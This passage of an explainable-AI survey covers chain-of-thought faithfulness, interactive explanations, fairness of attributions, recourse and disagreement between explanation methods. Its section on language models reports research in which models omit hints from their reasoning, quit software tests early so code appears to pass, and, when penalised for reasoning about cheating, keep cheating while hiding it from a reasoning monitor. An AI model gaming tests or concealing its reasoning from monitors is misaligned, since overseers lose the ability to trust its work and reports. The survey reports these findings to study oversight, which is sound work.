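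When nobody has marked any features, Ross and colleagues train a series of models that rely on different ones, and an expert can pick the model whose reasons make sense. A person might also know why two cases differ without being able to say which features matter in general. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses Frank, a system that questions users when they give different labels to similar examples, and proposes letting them reply with a contrast, such as "property A is much larger in this one". A loan officer could explain treating our applicant and her brother differently by pointing to their savings. Splitting that reply into one explanation for each person would lose the fact that their equal incomes played no part.

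### Models that explain themselves in words

TalkToModel's replies report the results of calculations it runs on a classifier. People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, but the model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. The same may be true of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

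Researchers can test such text by changing the input. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. The measure is

$$\Pr(\text{text mentions the hint} \mid \text{hint changed the answer})$$

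On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of influence, but it shows that a detailed and plausible explanation can leave out the deciding factor.

Incomplete reasoning can still help people detect misconduct. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes quit software tests early so its code would appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. In a related experiment, researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. The model then cheated less often, but it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning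 when it did.

Google has since seen the same thing happen by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The first run was small and not part of any released model, so the 36.4% isn't an estimate for Gemini 4. But the result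 does mean that the reliability of a model's explanations depends on how the developer trained it, which users usually can't find out.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. This is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning text should have difficulty hiding anything there. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Visible reasoning may also be shrinking. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

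Users can treat a model's explanation of its decision as a guess and test it. If a language model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, the lender can resubmit the application with a higher income. If the model rejects the new version too, low income alone didn't determine the decision.

### Does interaction improve understanding?

The most direct evidence is a 2019 experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in which 199 people used different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Those who could change the inputs and see the result understood the algorithm better than those given static explanations, but took longer. They did not trust the algorithm any more or less, which is evidence against the suspicion that interaction mainly makes people more trusting.

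TalkToModel's user study found larger effects, but on a narrower question. Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answer ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
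| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

When skipped questions are counted as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Both tools are interactive, so the study shows that typing a question works better than searching through menus, but it provides little evidence about interaction itself. The questions were also about facts that the tools could look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Someone could answer all ten correctly and still be unable to predict what the model would do with a new patient. The 13 professionals made no mistakes with TalkToModel, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One wanted to look at the data and reach their own conclusion.

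Checking a language model's reasoning is more demanding. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who saw the reasoning as an interactive graph found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read it as ordinary text, but the graph users weren't significantly faster. Some of the improvement may come from the graph's layout, since a static graph would also make the steps easier to follow.

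Giving users more control over an explanation doesn't always help them. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of a bird classifier. People liked filtering an explanation or laying it over the photo, but 12 of them found it overwhelming to edit the photo and compare the results, because there were 64 possible edited images. They still used the edits to clear up things that had confused them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search for video clips of an agent's behaviour. Five users worked out what triggered a change in the agent's behaviour, and four of them confirmed it by searching for more clips. This is useful, and a fixed set of clips doesn't allow it, but five people is a very small sample, and they had already found the right idea.

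Trust becomes a problem when the model is wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues compared a conversational explainer with a dashboard. The conversational explainer improved understanding and raised trust, but people relied too much on the model with either tool, and using a language model for the conversation made this worse. Fluent answers may make people feel they understand more than they do.

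User ratings are unlikely to reveal this. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which didn't study interaction, gave people actionable explanations, empty "placebo" explanations or none. The average error in the final test was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with no explanation, yet the three groups' satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly.

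## Fairness-focused explanations

An explanation method that works well on average can still work badly for women or an ethnic minority. Some fairness researchers measure and try to reduce these differences in explanation quality. Others use explanations to find out whether and why a model treats groups differently. These aims are separate because an accurate explanation can describe a discriminatory model, and a model that treats everyone alike can have explanations that are accurate only for men.

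### Three definitions of fairness

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the lender's decision (1 for approval), $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and $A$ a protected attribute such as sex, with values $a$ and $b$.

- *Demographic parity* means equal approval rates: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$.
- *Equalized odds* means equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who wouldn't: $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$.
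- *Counterfactual fairness* means that a person's chance of approval would be the same if their protected attribute, and everything it affects, had been different: $\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}=1 \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow b}=1 \mid x, a)$. The arrow marks an intervention in a causal model, and $x$ stands for the person's features.

Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women would repay a loan, and a lender predicts perfectly who will. It approves 80% of men and 60% of women, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness can fail even if the model never uses sex. If employers pay women less, a rejected woman might have earned enough for the loan had she been a man.

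*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) discusses a further requirement, that approvals and rejections be equally reliable for every group. A model generally can't satisfy this requirement, demographic parity and equalized odds all at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice among them before an audit can begin.

### Tracing a gap in approvals

Suppose ten men and ten women apply to our lender, each with a debt of 10. Eight of the men have an income of 50 and savings of 10, which is just enough for approval, and two have an income of 40 and savings of 5. Four of the women have an income of 50 and savings of 10, two have 50 and 5, and four have 40 and 5. The lender approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women.

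Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, use Shapley values to divide such a gap among the features. The value of a set $S$ of features is the gap that remains when applicants keep their own figures for those features and take the rest from a randomly chosen applicant $x'$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}) \mid A=a\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}) \mid A=b\bigr]$$

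Here $f$ is the model's output and $\bar{S}$ is the set of features outside $S$.

| Figures that applicants keep | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| income | 48% | 36% | 12 |
| savings | 56% | 28% | 28 |
| both | 80% | 40% | 40 |

Income adds 12 points to the gap and savings add 28, whichever comes first. Together they account for all 40 points.

This division doesn't show why the women have less in savings. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a method that divides the gap among causal paths instead of features. Suppose that in a larger population men earn 55 on average and women 45, and both save a fifth of their income and have equal debts. The average scores differ by 26 points, 20 from income and 6 from savings. If women save less because they earn less, 20 points follow the path sex → income → score, and the other 6 follow sex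 → income → savings → score. Urging women to save a larger share of their pay would not address the cause. *On Explaining Unfairness* also covers methods that search for the kinds of training cases whose removal would reduce unfairness most.

Even a correct breakdown of the gap by feature does not settle what to do about it. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues calculate each feature's contribution for each group separately before taking the difference, which shows who would lose from a change. If a feature raises men's approval rate by 15 points and women's by 5, reducing its influence narrows the gap but leaves both groups with fewer loans. If it raises men's rate by 5 points and lowers women's by 5, reducing its influence narrows the gap by raising women's rate and lowering men's.

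Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried this on US census data, using five related ways of dividing the gap. Most of the five showed age and weekly working hours counting against women, and marital status counting against men. Begley and colleagues had used the same data and found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap between the sexes. The results may differ partly because Begley and colleagues fill in absent features from other people's records, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop them. An auditor who wants to attribute a gap to a particular feature should therefore check that more than one method gives the same result.

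### When other features stand in for sex

The loan formula doesn't use sex, so sex has a Shapley value of zero for every applicant. The lender still approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, because their incomes and savings differ. Features that carry information about a protected attribute are called *proxies*.

Begley and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model that predicts from the census data who earns more than $50,000. They compared it with a retrained version whose output didn't depend on sex. The two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Most of the influence sex had on the predictions had shifted to marital status and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". The zero for sex correctly described the model's inputs, but demographic parity depends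 on how the predictions are distributed between the sexes, whatever the inputs.

A high attribution for sex can be equally misleading. When Begley and colleagues corrected the model to satisfy demographic parity, the corrected model used sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other features almost exactly. An auditor who checked only whether the model used sex would have preferred the uncorrected model, even though its demographic parity gap was larger.

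The Shapley values for the gap avoid part of this problem because they must add up to the whole gap. A model can shift attribution from sex to marital status, but the total falls only if the gap does. An auditor could detect the gap just by counting approvals, but the Shapley values help to find where it arises. People still have to decide which features a lender may legitimately use. Begley and colleagues allow for this with *conditional* demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike on features that the auditor has accepted as legitimate.

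*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) compares the groups' whole distributions of Shapley values and identifies the features responsible for any difference. This can reveal different reasons behind equal approval rates. The test is also strict. If men usually reach 120 points through income and women through savings, the loan formula fails even though it applies the same weights to everyone.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

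Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups. Their main measure was how often a simple explanation model makes the same prediction as the model it explains. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's result for the worst-explained group fell below its overall average.

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
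|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar | race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps were usually larger for neural networks, possibly because LIME's linear fit suits a logistic regression better. Additive models and small decision trees that imitated a whole model had gaps too, of up to 13.5 points.

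The worst-explained group was sometimes the majority. For the neural network trained on census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse-explained sex was only 6.9 points below the average. An average lies closer to the larger group's value, so the worse-explained sex must have been men, who make up about two thirds of that dataset.

SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, which is expected because its contributions always add up to the prediction for every person. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make them readable.

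In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a test that SHAP doesn't pass automatically. They added noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the prediction changed. The change should be small if those five are the important features. They also measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeated runs agreed, and how many features each explanation used. Their data covered credit applicants, students and criminal defendants.

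Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight, so the differences are real, though most comparisons showed no significant difference. Eleven of the 30 concerned the number of features, which Dai and colleagues don't consider unfair in itself, because a model may actually use more features for one group. SHAP looks perfectly fair on one measure but among the least fair on others, with significant differences in 8 of its 27 comparisons. Integrated Gradients had 9 and LIME had 3.

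Unequal errors can also give a false picture of the model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \overline{E - B}\,_{a} - \overline{E - B}\,_{b}$$

where $B$ is the original model, $E$ is the explanation model, "gap" is the difference in approval rates, and the bars are average errors within each group. Suppose the lender's model approves half of men and half of women. An explanation model agrees with it except that it wrongly approves another 10% of men and wrongly rejects 10% of women. It is right about the model for 90% of each sex, so its fidelity gap is zero, but it makes the lender appear to favour men by 20 points. Auditors should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

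Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong helped on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but gaps of one or two points remained. Balancing the groups in the data for the decision trees mostly didn't help. Making the underlying network fairer cut the trees' gap on the law-school data from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well they ranked the students rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When the researchers brought that network close to demographic parity, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass.

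It is less clear how much these gaps harm people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated law-school admissions and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately an admissions officer judged men and women. They took their assumptions about how people respond to explanations from a study of a different task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Explanation fairness as invariance

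Popoola and Sheppard propose a single definition to cover the different measures. An explanation method $E$ is fair if, for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\Pr\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}},\, A=a\bigr) = \Pr\bigl(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x_{\text{rel}},\, A=b\bigr)$$

$X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the task, but not the protected attribute or its proxies. The dot stands for any set of possible explanations, so the whole distribution has to match across groups. Among people who are alike in every relevant way, the explanations shouldn't depend on the group. They call this *conditional invariance*.

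The result depends heavily on which features count as relevant. If income, savings and debt all count, Shapley values for the loan formula satisfy the definition, because two people with the same three figures always get the same values. If the auditor excludes savings as a proxy for sex, the comparison is between men and women with the same income and debt. Their explanations will differ if their savings do, so the same method fails.

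Popoola and Sheppard also list five axioms for a fair explanation system.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Process Consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations |
| Counterfactual Stability | A person's explanation stays about the same if only their protected attribute changes |
| Distributional Parity | Explanations have similar distributions in every group |
| Actionability Symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs about the same on average in every group |
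| Epistemic Accessibility | People in every group can understand, contest and act on their explanations |

The axioms require more than the definition does. If women earn less on average, their Shapley values for income will be lower, which violates Distributional Parity even when every man and woman with identical finances gets an identical explanation. Epistemic Accessibility has no established measure, and testing it requires studies with people.

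Several newer measures cover parts of this list. EDiff changes only a person's protected attribute and adds up the resulting changes in attributions. It would be zero for the loan formula, which ignores sex, so it would miss the effect of proxies. GESD compares how much each group's explanations change when the input changes slightly. Whether an audit finds a problem can depend on the choice of explainer. Popoola and Sheppard, who developed GESD, found no significant difference on recidivism data with SHAP alone ($p = 0.96$) but a strong one with SHAP and LIME combined ($p = 0.002$).

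They also developed FairX, which penalises differences in explanations during training, and report that it reduced those differences by 65–83% on four datasets. Making decisions fairer doesn't automatically make their explanations fairer. On the COMPAS recidivism data, penalising only unequal outcomes made the explanations 14% less equal, whereas also penalising unequal explanations made them 24% more equal.

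The survey's explanation for these differences in quality is less well supported. It proposes that minorities get worse explanations because training data contains fewer people like them, and cites Begley and colleagues as evidence that explanations have lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. But the experiments in that paper use census and recidivism data, and measure unfairness in predictions, not the quality of explanations. Scarce data may still be a cause, but it can't be the only one, because the larger group had the worse explanations in the census result.

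### Unequal recourse

Two groups with equal approval rates can still face unequal obstacles after a rejection. Suppose the lender approves half of men and half of women, and the rejected men score 100 on average, 20 points short of approval, while the rejected women score 80, 40 points short. Each extra thousand in savings adds 3 points, so the men need 6.7 thousand more on average and the women need 13.3 thousand. If the men can save 4 thousand a year and the women 2 thousand, the men need 1.7 years and the women 6.7. The women need four times as long because they must save twice as much at half the rate.

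Popoola and Sheppard report that Berk Ustun and colleagues found such disparities in credit data in 2019. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues later showed that even a counterfactually fair model can impose unequal burdens.

The lender could lower the threshold for women, but this has side effects. Suppose the rejected women score 60, 80 and 100. Lowering their threshold from 120 to 100 doesn't remove the 20-point difference, because the woman with 100 is now approved and the remaining two need 30 more points on average. At a threshold of 90 they need 20 more, the same as the men. But the lender then approves more women than men, which breaks demographic parity, and it approves a woman with 100 points while rejecting a man with the same finances.

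Another option is to train the model so that the average cost of recourse is similar across groups. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2019 method by Gupta and colleagues that does this, reportedly with only a small loss of accuracy.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and change how counterfactuals are chosen. In their example, two people have comparable finances, but one is told to earn 10,000 more and the other to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. To avoid this, their method requires that similar people get similar advice. It also aims for *equal effectiveness*, meaning that the same share of each group can obtain approval, and *equal choice of recourse*, meaning that each group has a similar number of options. Popoola and Sheppard wrongly describe the paper as a study of causal recourse under changing data.

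A program learns to find such counterfactuals by trial and error, with rewards for fairness, closeness and plausibility. Ezzeddine and colleagues report that it achieved both individual and group fairness on three benchmark datasets while keeping the counterfactuals close and plausible. They acknowledge that the two kinds of fairness often conflict, since advice that balances the groups may not be the best advice for each person.

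Better advice also can't lower a fixed model's requirements. A woman with 80 points needs 13.3 more in savings if nothing else changes, and no truthful counterfactual can reduce that. To equalize costs without changing the model, the lender would have to tell the men to save more than they need to. Equal effectiveness and equal choice are more sensible goals here, but a large difference in cost is a reason to examine the model.

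### What auditors need

A dishonest provider can make an unfair model's explanations look fair. Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post hoc methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" (fairness in the reasons for decisions). They argue that for any model-agnostic method, there is a fair model and an unfair one that it can't tell apart.

This is a good reason not to accept explanations as a certificate, but the claim is too broad. The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't cover post hoc methods that use a model's internals or cases where the auditor already knows a lot about the model, for example that it is linear. The survey also contradicts itself about a 2020 paper by Christopher Anders and colleagues, first crediting it with an impossibility proof and then saying that it gave specific constructions and no universal theorem.

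Auditors need access that doesn't depend on the provider's own explanations. They should be able to see the actual decisions for each group, inspect the training data, and run the model that the lender really uses on cases of their own choosing. Popoola and Sheppard recommend six steps:

1. Compare outcomes between groups.
2. Compare the distributions of explanations.
3. Change only the protected attribute and see whether the explanation changes.
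4. Compare the cost of recourse.
5. Repeat the comparisons of explanations and recourse on later data.
6. Test whether people in each group understand their explanations and know how to contest a decision.

Programs can carry out the first four steps, so there is little excuse for skipping them. Even so, lenders don't learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, so they can't establish equalized odds from their records alone. Assessing counterfactual fairness also requires assumptions about what the protected attribute affects, even with direct access to the model's weights.

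## Where the families combine and where they conflict

Fairness auditors use several families at once, because attributions help them trace a gap in approvals and counterfactuals help them measure how much applicants would have to change to be approved. Auditors can combine most families, since the family names describe different aspects of an explanation. Some researchers have gone further and merged two kinds of explanation into one calculation.

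### Hybrids of attributions and counterfactuals

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, get attributions as a by-product of a counterfactual search. Their program starts from random cases and adjusts them until the model gives the wanted prediction. Its loss also rewards small changes, few changes, resemblance to real cases and variety among the results. If the search settles on a poor solution, the program adds noise to the changed features and tries again. At every step it records the gradient of the model's output, and at the end it averages them:

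$$\text{Attr}_i = \Bigl|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial f(x'_t)}{\partial x'_i}\,\Bigr|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $x'_t$ is the candidate at step $t$. The formula resembles Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line. But GradCFA drops the sign, and because it doesn't multiply the average by the distance travelled, its scores don't add up to the change in the output.

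The loan model has the same gradient everywhere, so if the program first divides each figure by its typical spread (10 for income, 5 for savings and 5 for debt), every applicant gets scores of 20 for income, 15 for savings and 5 for debt. An applicant can't tell from the debt score alone whether to borrow more or less. An applicant who also receives the counterfactual "an income of 60" learns one change that works, and learns from the scores that the model responds to savings too.

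On test cases from a credit-approval dataset, GradCFA averaged 0.81 across five measures, compared with 0.71 for DiCE, 0.64 for Wachter's method and 0.63 for CARE. Wachter's counterfactuals were closer to the original cases, but GradCFA's were more varied and more plausible. The comparison gives GradCFA an advantage, because the measures closely match the terms in its loss and Sanderson and colleagues tuned its settings on the same test cases. The measures cover only the counterfactuals, not the attributions.

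A second hybrid uses a counterfactual as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that the usual black baseline suits medical images badly, because darkness can be a sign of disease. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that the muscles aren't contracting. A black baseline gives such dark regions almost no credit, as with the crow's black feathers. The researchers want a baseline that shows no sign of the disease, looks like a real scan and stays close to the patient's own, so they used image-generating models to produce a healthy version of each scan.

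In the loan example, using the counterfactual (60, 5, 15) as the baseline gives attributions of −40 for income and 0 for the other two features. Using (40, 18.3, 15) gives −40 for savings instead. Both sets of attributions add up to the 40 missing points, but each gives a nonzero value only to the feature its counterfactual changed. The distance measure determines which counterfactual is closest, so it also determines the attribution.

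The table shows how much of the total attribution fell outside the region annotators marked as diseased. "Difference alone" means subtracting the healthy version from the scan, without Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Oesophagus recordings | Chest x-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Best counterfactual baseline | 72% | 85% | 60% |
| Best difference alone | 87% | 97% | 89% |

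The hybrid does better than either of its components, though most of the attribution still falls outside the marked region. These figures measure agreement with the annotators, and a classifier may rely on something they didn't mark. The team tried a more direct test, replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how the prediction changed. A map restricted to the marked region should have done well, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. Either the classifiers were using other parts of the image or the replaced pixels confused them, and the test couldn't show which. So there is good evidence that the new maps look more sensible to doctors, but much less that they are more faithful to the classifier.

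### When explanations disagree

Developers more often run several methods on the same prediction and have to decide what to do when the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but not the same scores.

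Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

The table applies all six measures to our applicant. LIME gives 2, 3 and −1 for this applicant, and SHAP gives −20, −15 and −5. The first four measures use the top two features.

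| Measure | What has to match | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | the features | 1 |
| Rank agreement | the features and their positions | 0 |
| Sign agreement | the features and their signs | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | features, positions and signs | 0 |
| Rank correlation | the whole ranking | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | the order within each pair | 2/3 |

Three of the measures show total disagreement between the two explanations, yet both are correct. LIME's +2 means that more income would raise the score, while SHAP's −20 means that this applicant's income is below average. One interviewee complained that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Those explanations could also both have been right, if they measured different things.

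Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photos. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features to COMPAS's seven, and stronger still on text. On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels.

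Results on tabular data suggest that much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, consistently agreed with each other. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which measure how much each feature contributed to the output, also agreed with each other, but both disagreed strongly with plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

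Disagreement between two methods is evidence of a mistake only if both are meant to calculate the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat absent features alike, and finally that each has run long enough to give stable numbers. If the results still differ, the disagreement is real. In the loan model, the SHAP value for income is −20 when the baseline is the average applicant, so a program that returned −12 with that baseline would be wrong, but one that returned −40 with the counterfactual baseline would be correct. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and divide up interactions, and it searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

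Explanations can also conflict because the models differ, rather than the methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions for pairs of models that make the same prediction about the same person. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% shared none of the three. The loan formula and its alternative, 2.6 × income − debt, fitted the same past borrowers perfectly, but low savings can be a reason for rejection only under the first. Each attribution would still be faithful to its own model. A lender with several equally accurate models can therefore choose which reasons applicants receive, and an auditor who sees only one model won't know that the others would have led to different reasons.

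Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, but chose gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. They commonly said that the method they chose had better theory, was newer or suited tabular data, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for someone looking for mistakes, because a developer who preferred sensible explanations would have rejected the one showing that the husky classifier relied on snow. Of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their daily work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

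*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which would spare developers from choosing between conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but points out that methods which agree can all be wrong. For example, suppose a loan model gives no extra credit for savings above a certain level. For an applicant above that level, plain gradients and a narrowly focused LIME will both give savings a score of zero, even if her savings got her the loan.

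### Which kind of explanation helps people decide?

Faithful explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The main danger is *over-reliance*, which means following the model when it is wrong.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of explanation, feature scores and similar cases. Its 26 participants guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what a person's profession was from a short biography. They first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction with one of the two kinds of explanation. The example-based explanation showed two similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

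| Share of correct decisions | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with model and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with model and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Feature scores helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, so they made little difference overall. Similar cases helped when the model was right without doing noticeable harm when it was wrong. On the profession task, people who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong prediction ended up with the right answer 75.0% of the time with similar cases, but 41.2% with feature scores. Many of those shown similar cases had noticed that the model was wrong about both cases, and concluded that it was probably wrong again.

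That is a sensible way to use examples, but it makes the comparison with feature scores uneven. The examples came with the true answers, which revealed the model's mistakes on similar people, while the feature scores included no such information. Chen and colleagues also call their figures exploratory, because the sample was small and testing hypotheses wasn't their main aim. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so people without it might respond differently.

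Other experiments have produced conflicting results about examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that people relied on a model more appropriately with examples than with feature scores, but warns that high-quality examples can be deceptive. It cites an earlier study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which feature scores helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples didn't. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in a system that gave advice about managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow wrong advice, and neither led to better decisions than advice with no explanation.

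The largest of these comparisons, Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), used loan applications. It assigned 288 people to one of six conditions: no model, a prediction alone, or a prediction explained by similar cases, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. After eight practice applications with feedback, each person decided eight more. The planned test found no significant advantage in accuracy for feature scores. Counterfactuals looked slightly better, but they also missed the threshold of $p < 0.01$ that Cau and Spano had set in advance ($p = 0.0149$).

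The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on a later analysis that separated correct predictions from wrong ones. That analysis suggests that the gain came mostly when the model was wrong and almost disappeared when it was right. This result would be valuable if another study confirmed it, because it is the opposite of over-reliance. People also found the counterfactuals harder to understand. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation, as people followed confident predictions more often.

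Counterfactuals may not always protect people from over-reliance. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested feature scores, rules and counterfactuals on people predicting how business processes would turn out. In the group with the less accurate model, counterfactuals raised the average score for agreement with the model from 3.16 to 3.48, the highest of the three styles. Feature scores lowered agreement with both the more accurate and the less accurate model.

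Fluent written explanations seem riskier than any of these formats. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) simulated clinical decision support with medical experts and found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, though they could be helpful when the experts also saw a saliency map. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, so a correct explanation of wrong advice could do harm.

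### Predicting what a model will do next

Explanations can also help someone predict a model's behaviour, which researchers call *simulatability*. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this to compare feature attributions with models' own written explanations. They gave three small open language models a passage and a question. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The benefit of an explanation is

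$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Score}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

The score is the percentage of answers the judge predicted exactly. The table shows the gains averaged over the three models and 1,204 question pairs.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
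| Most influential sentence and the key words in it | +8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

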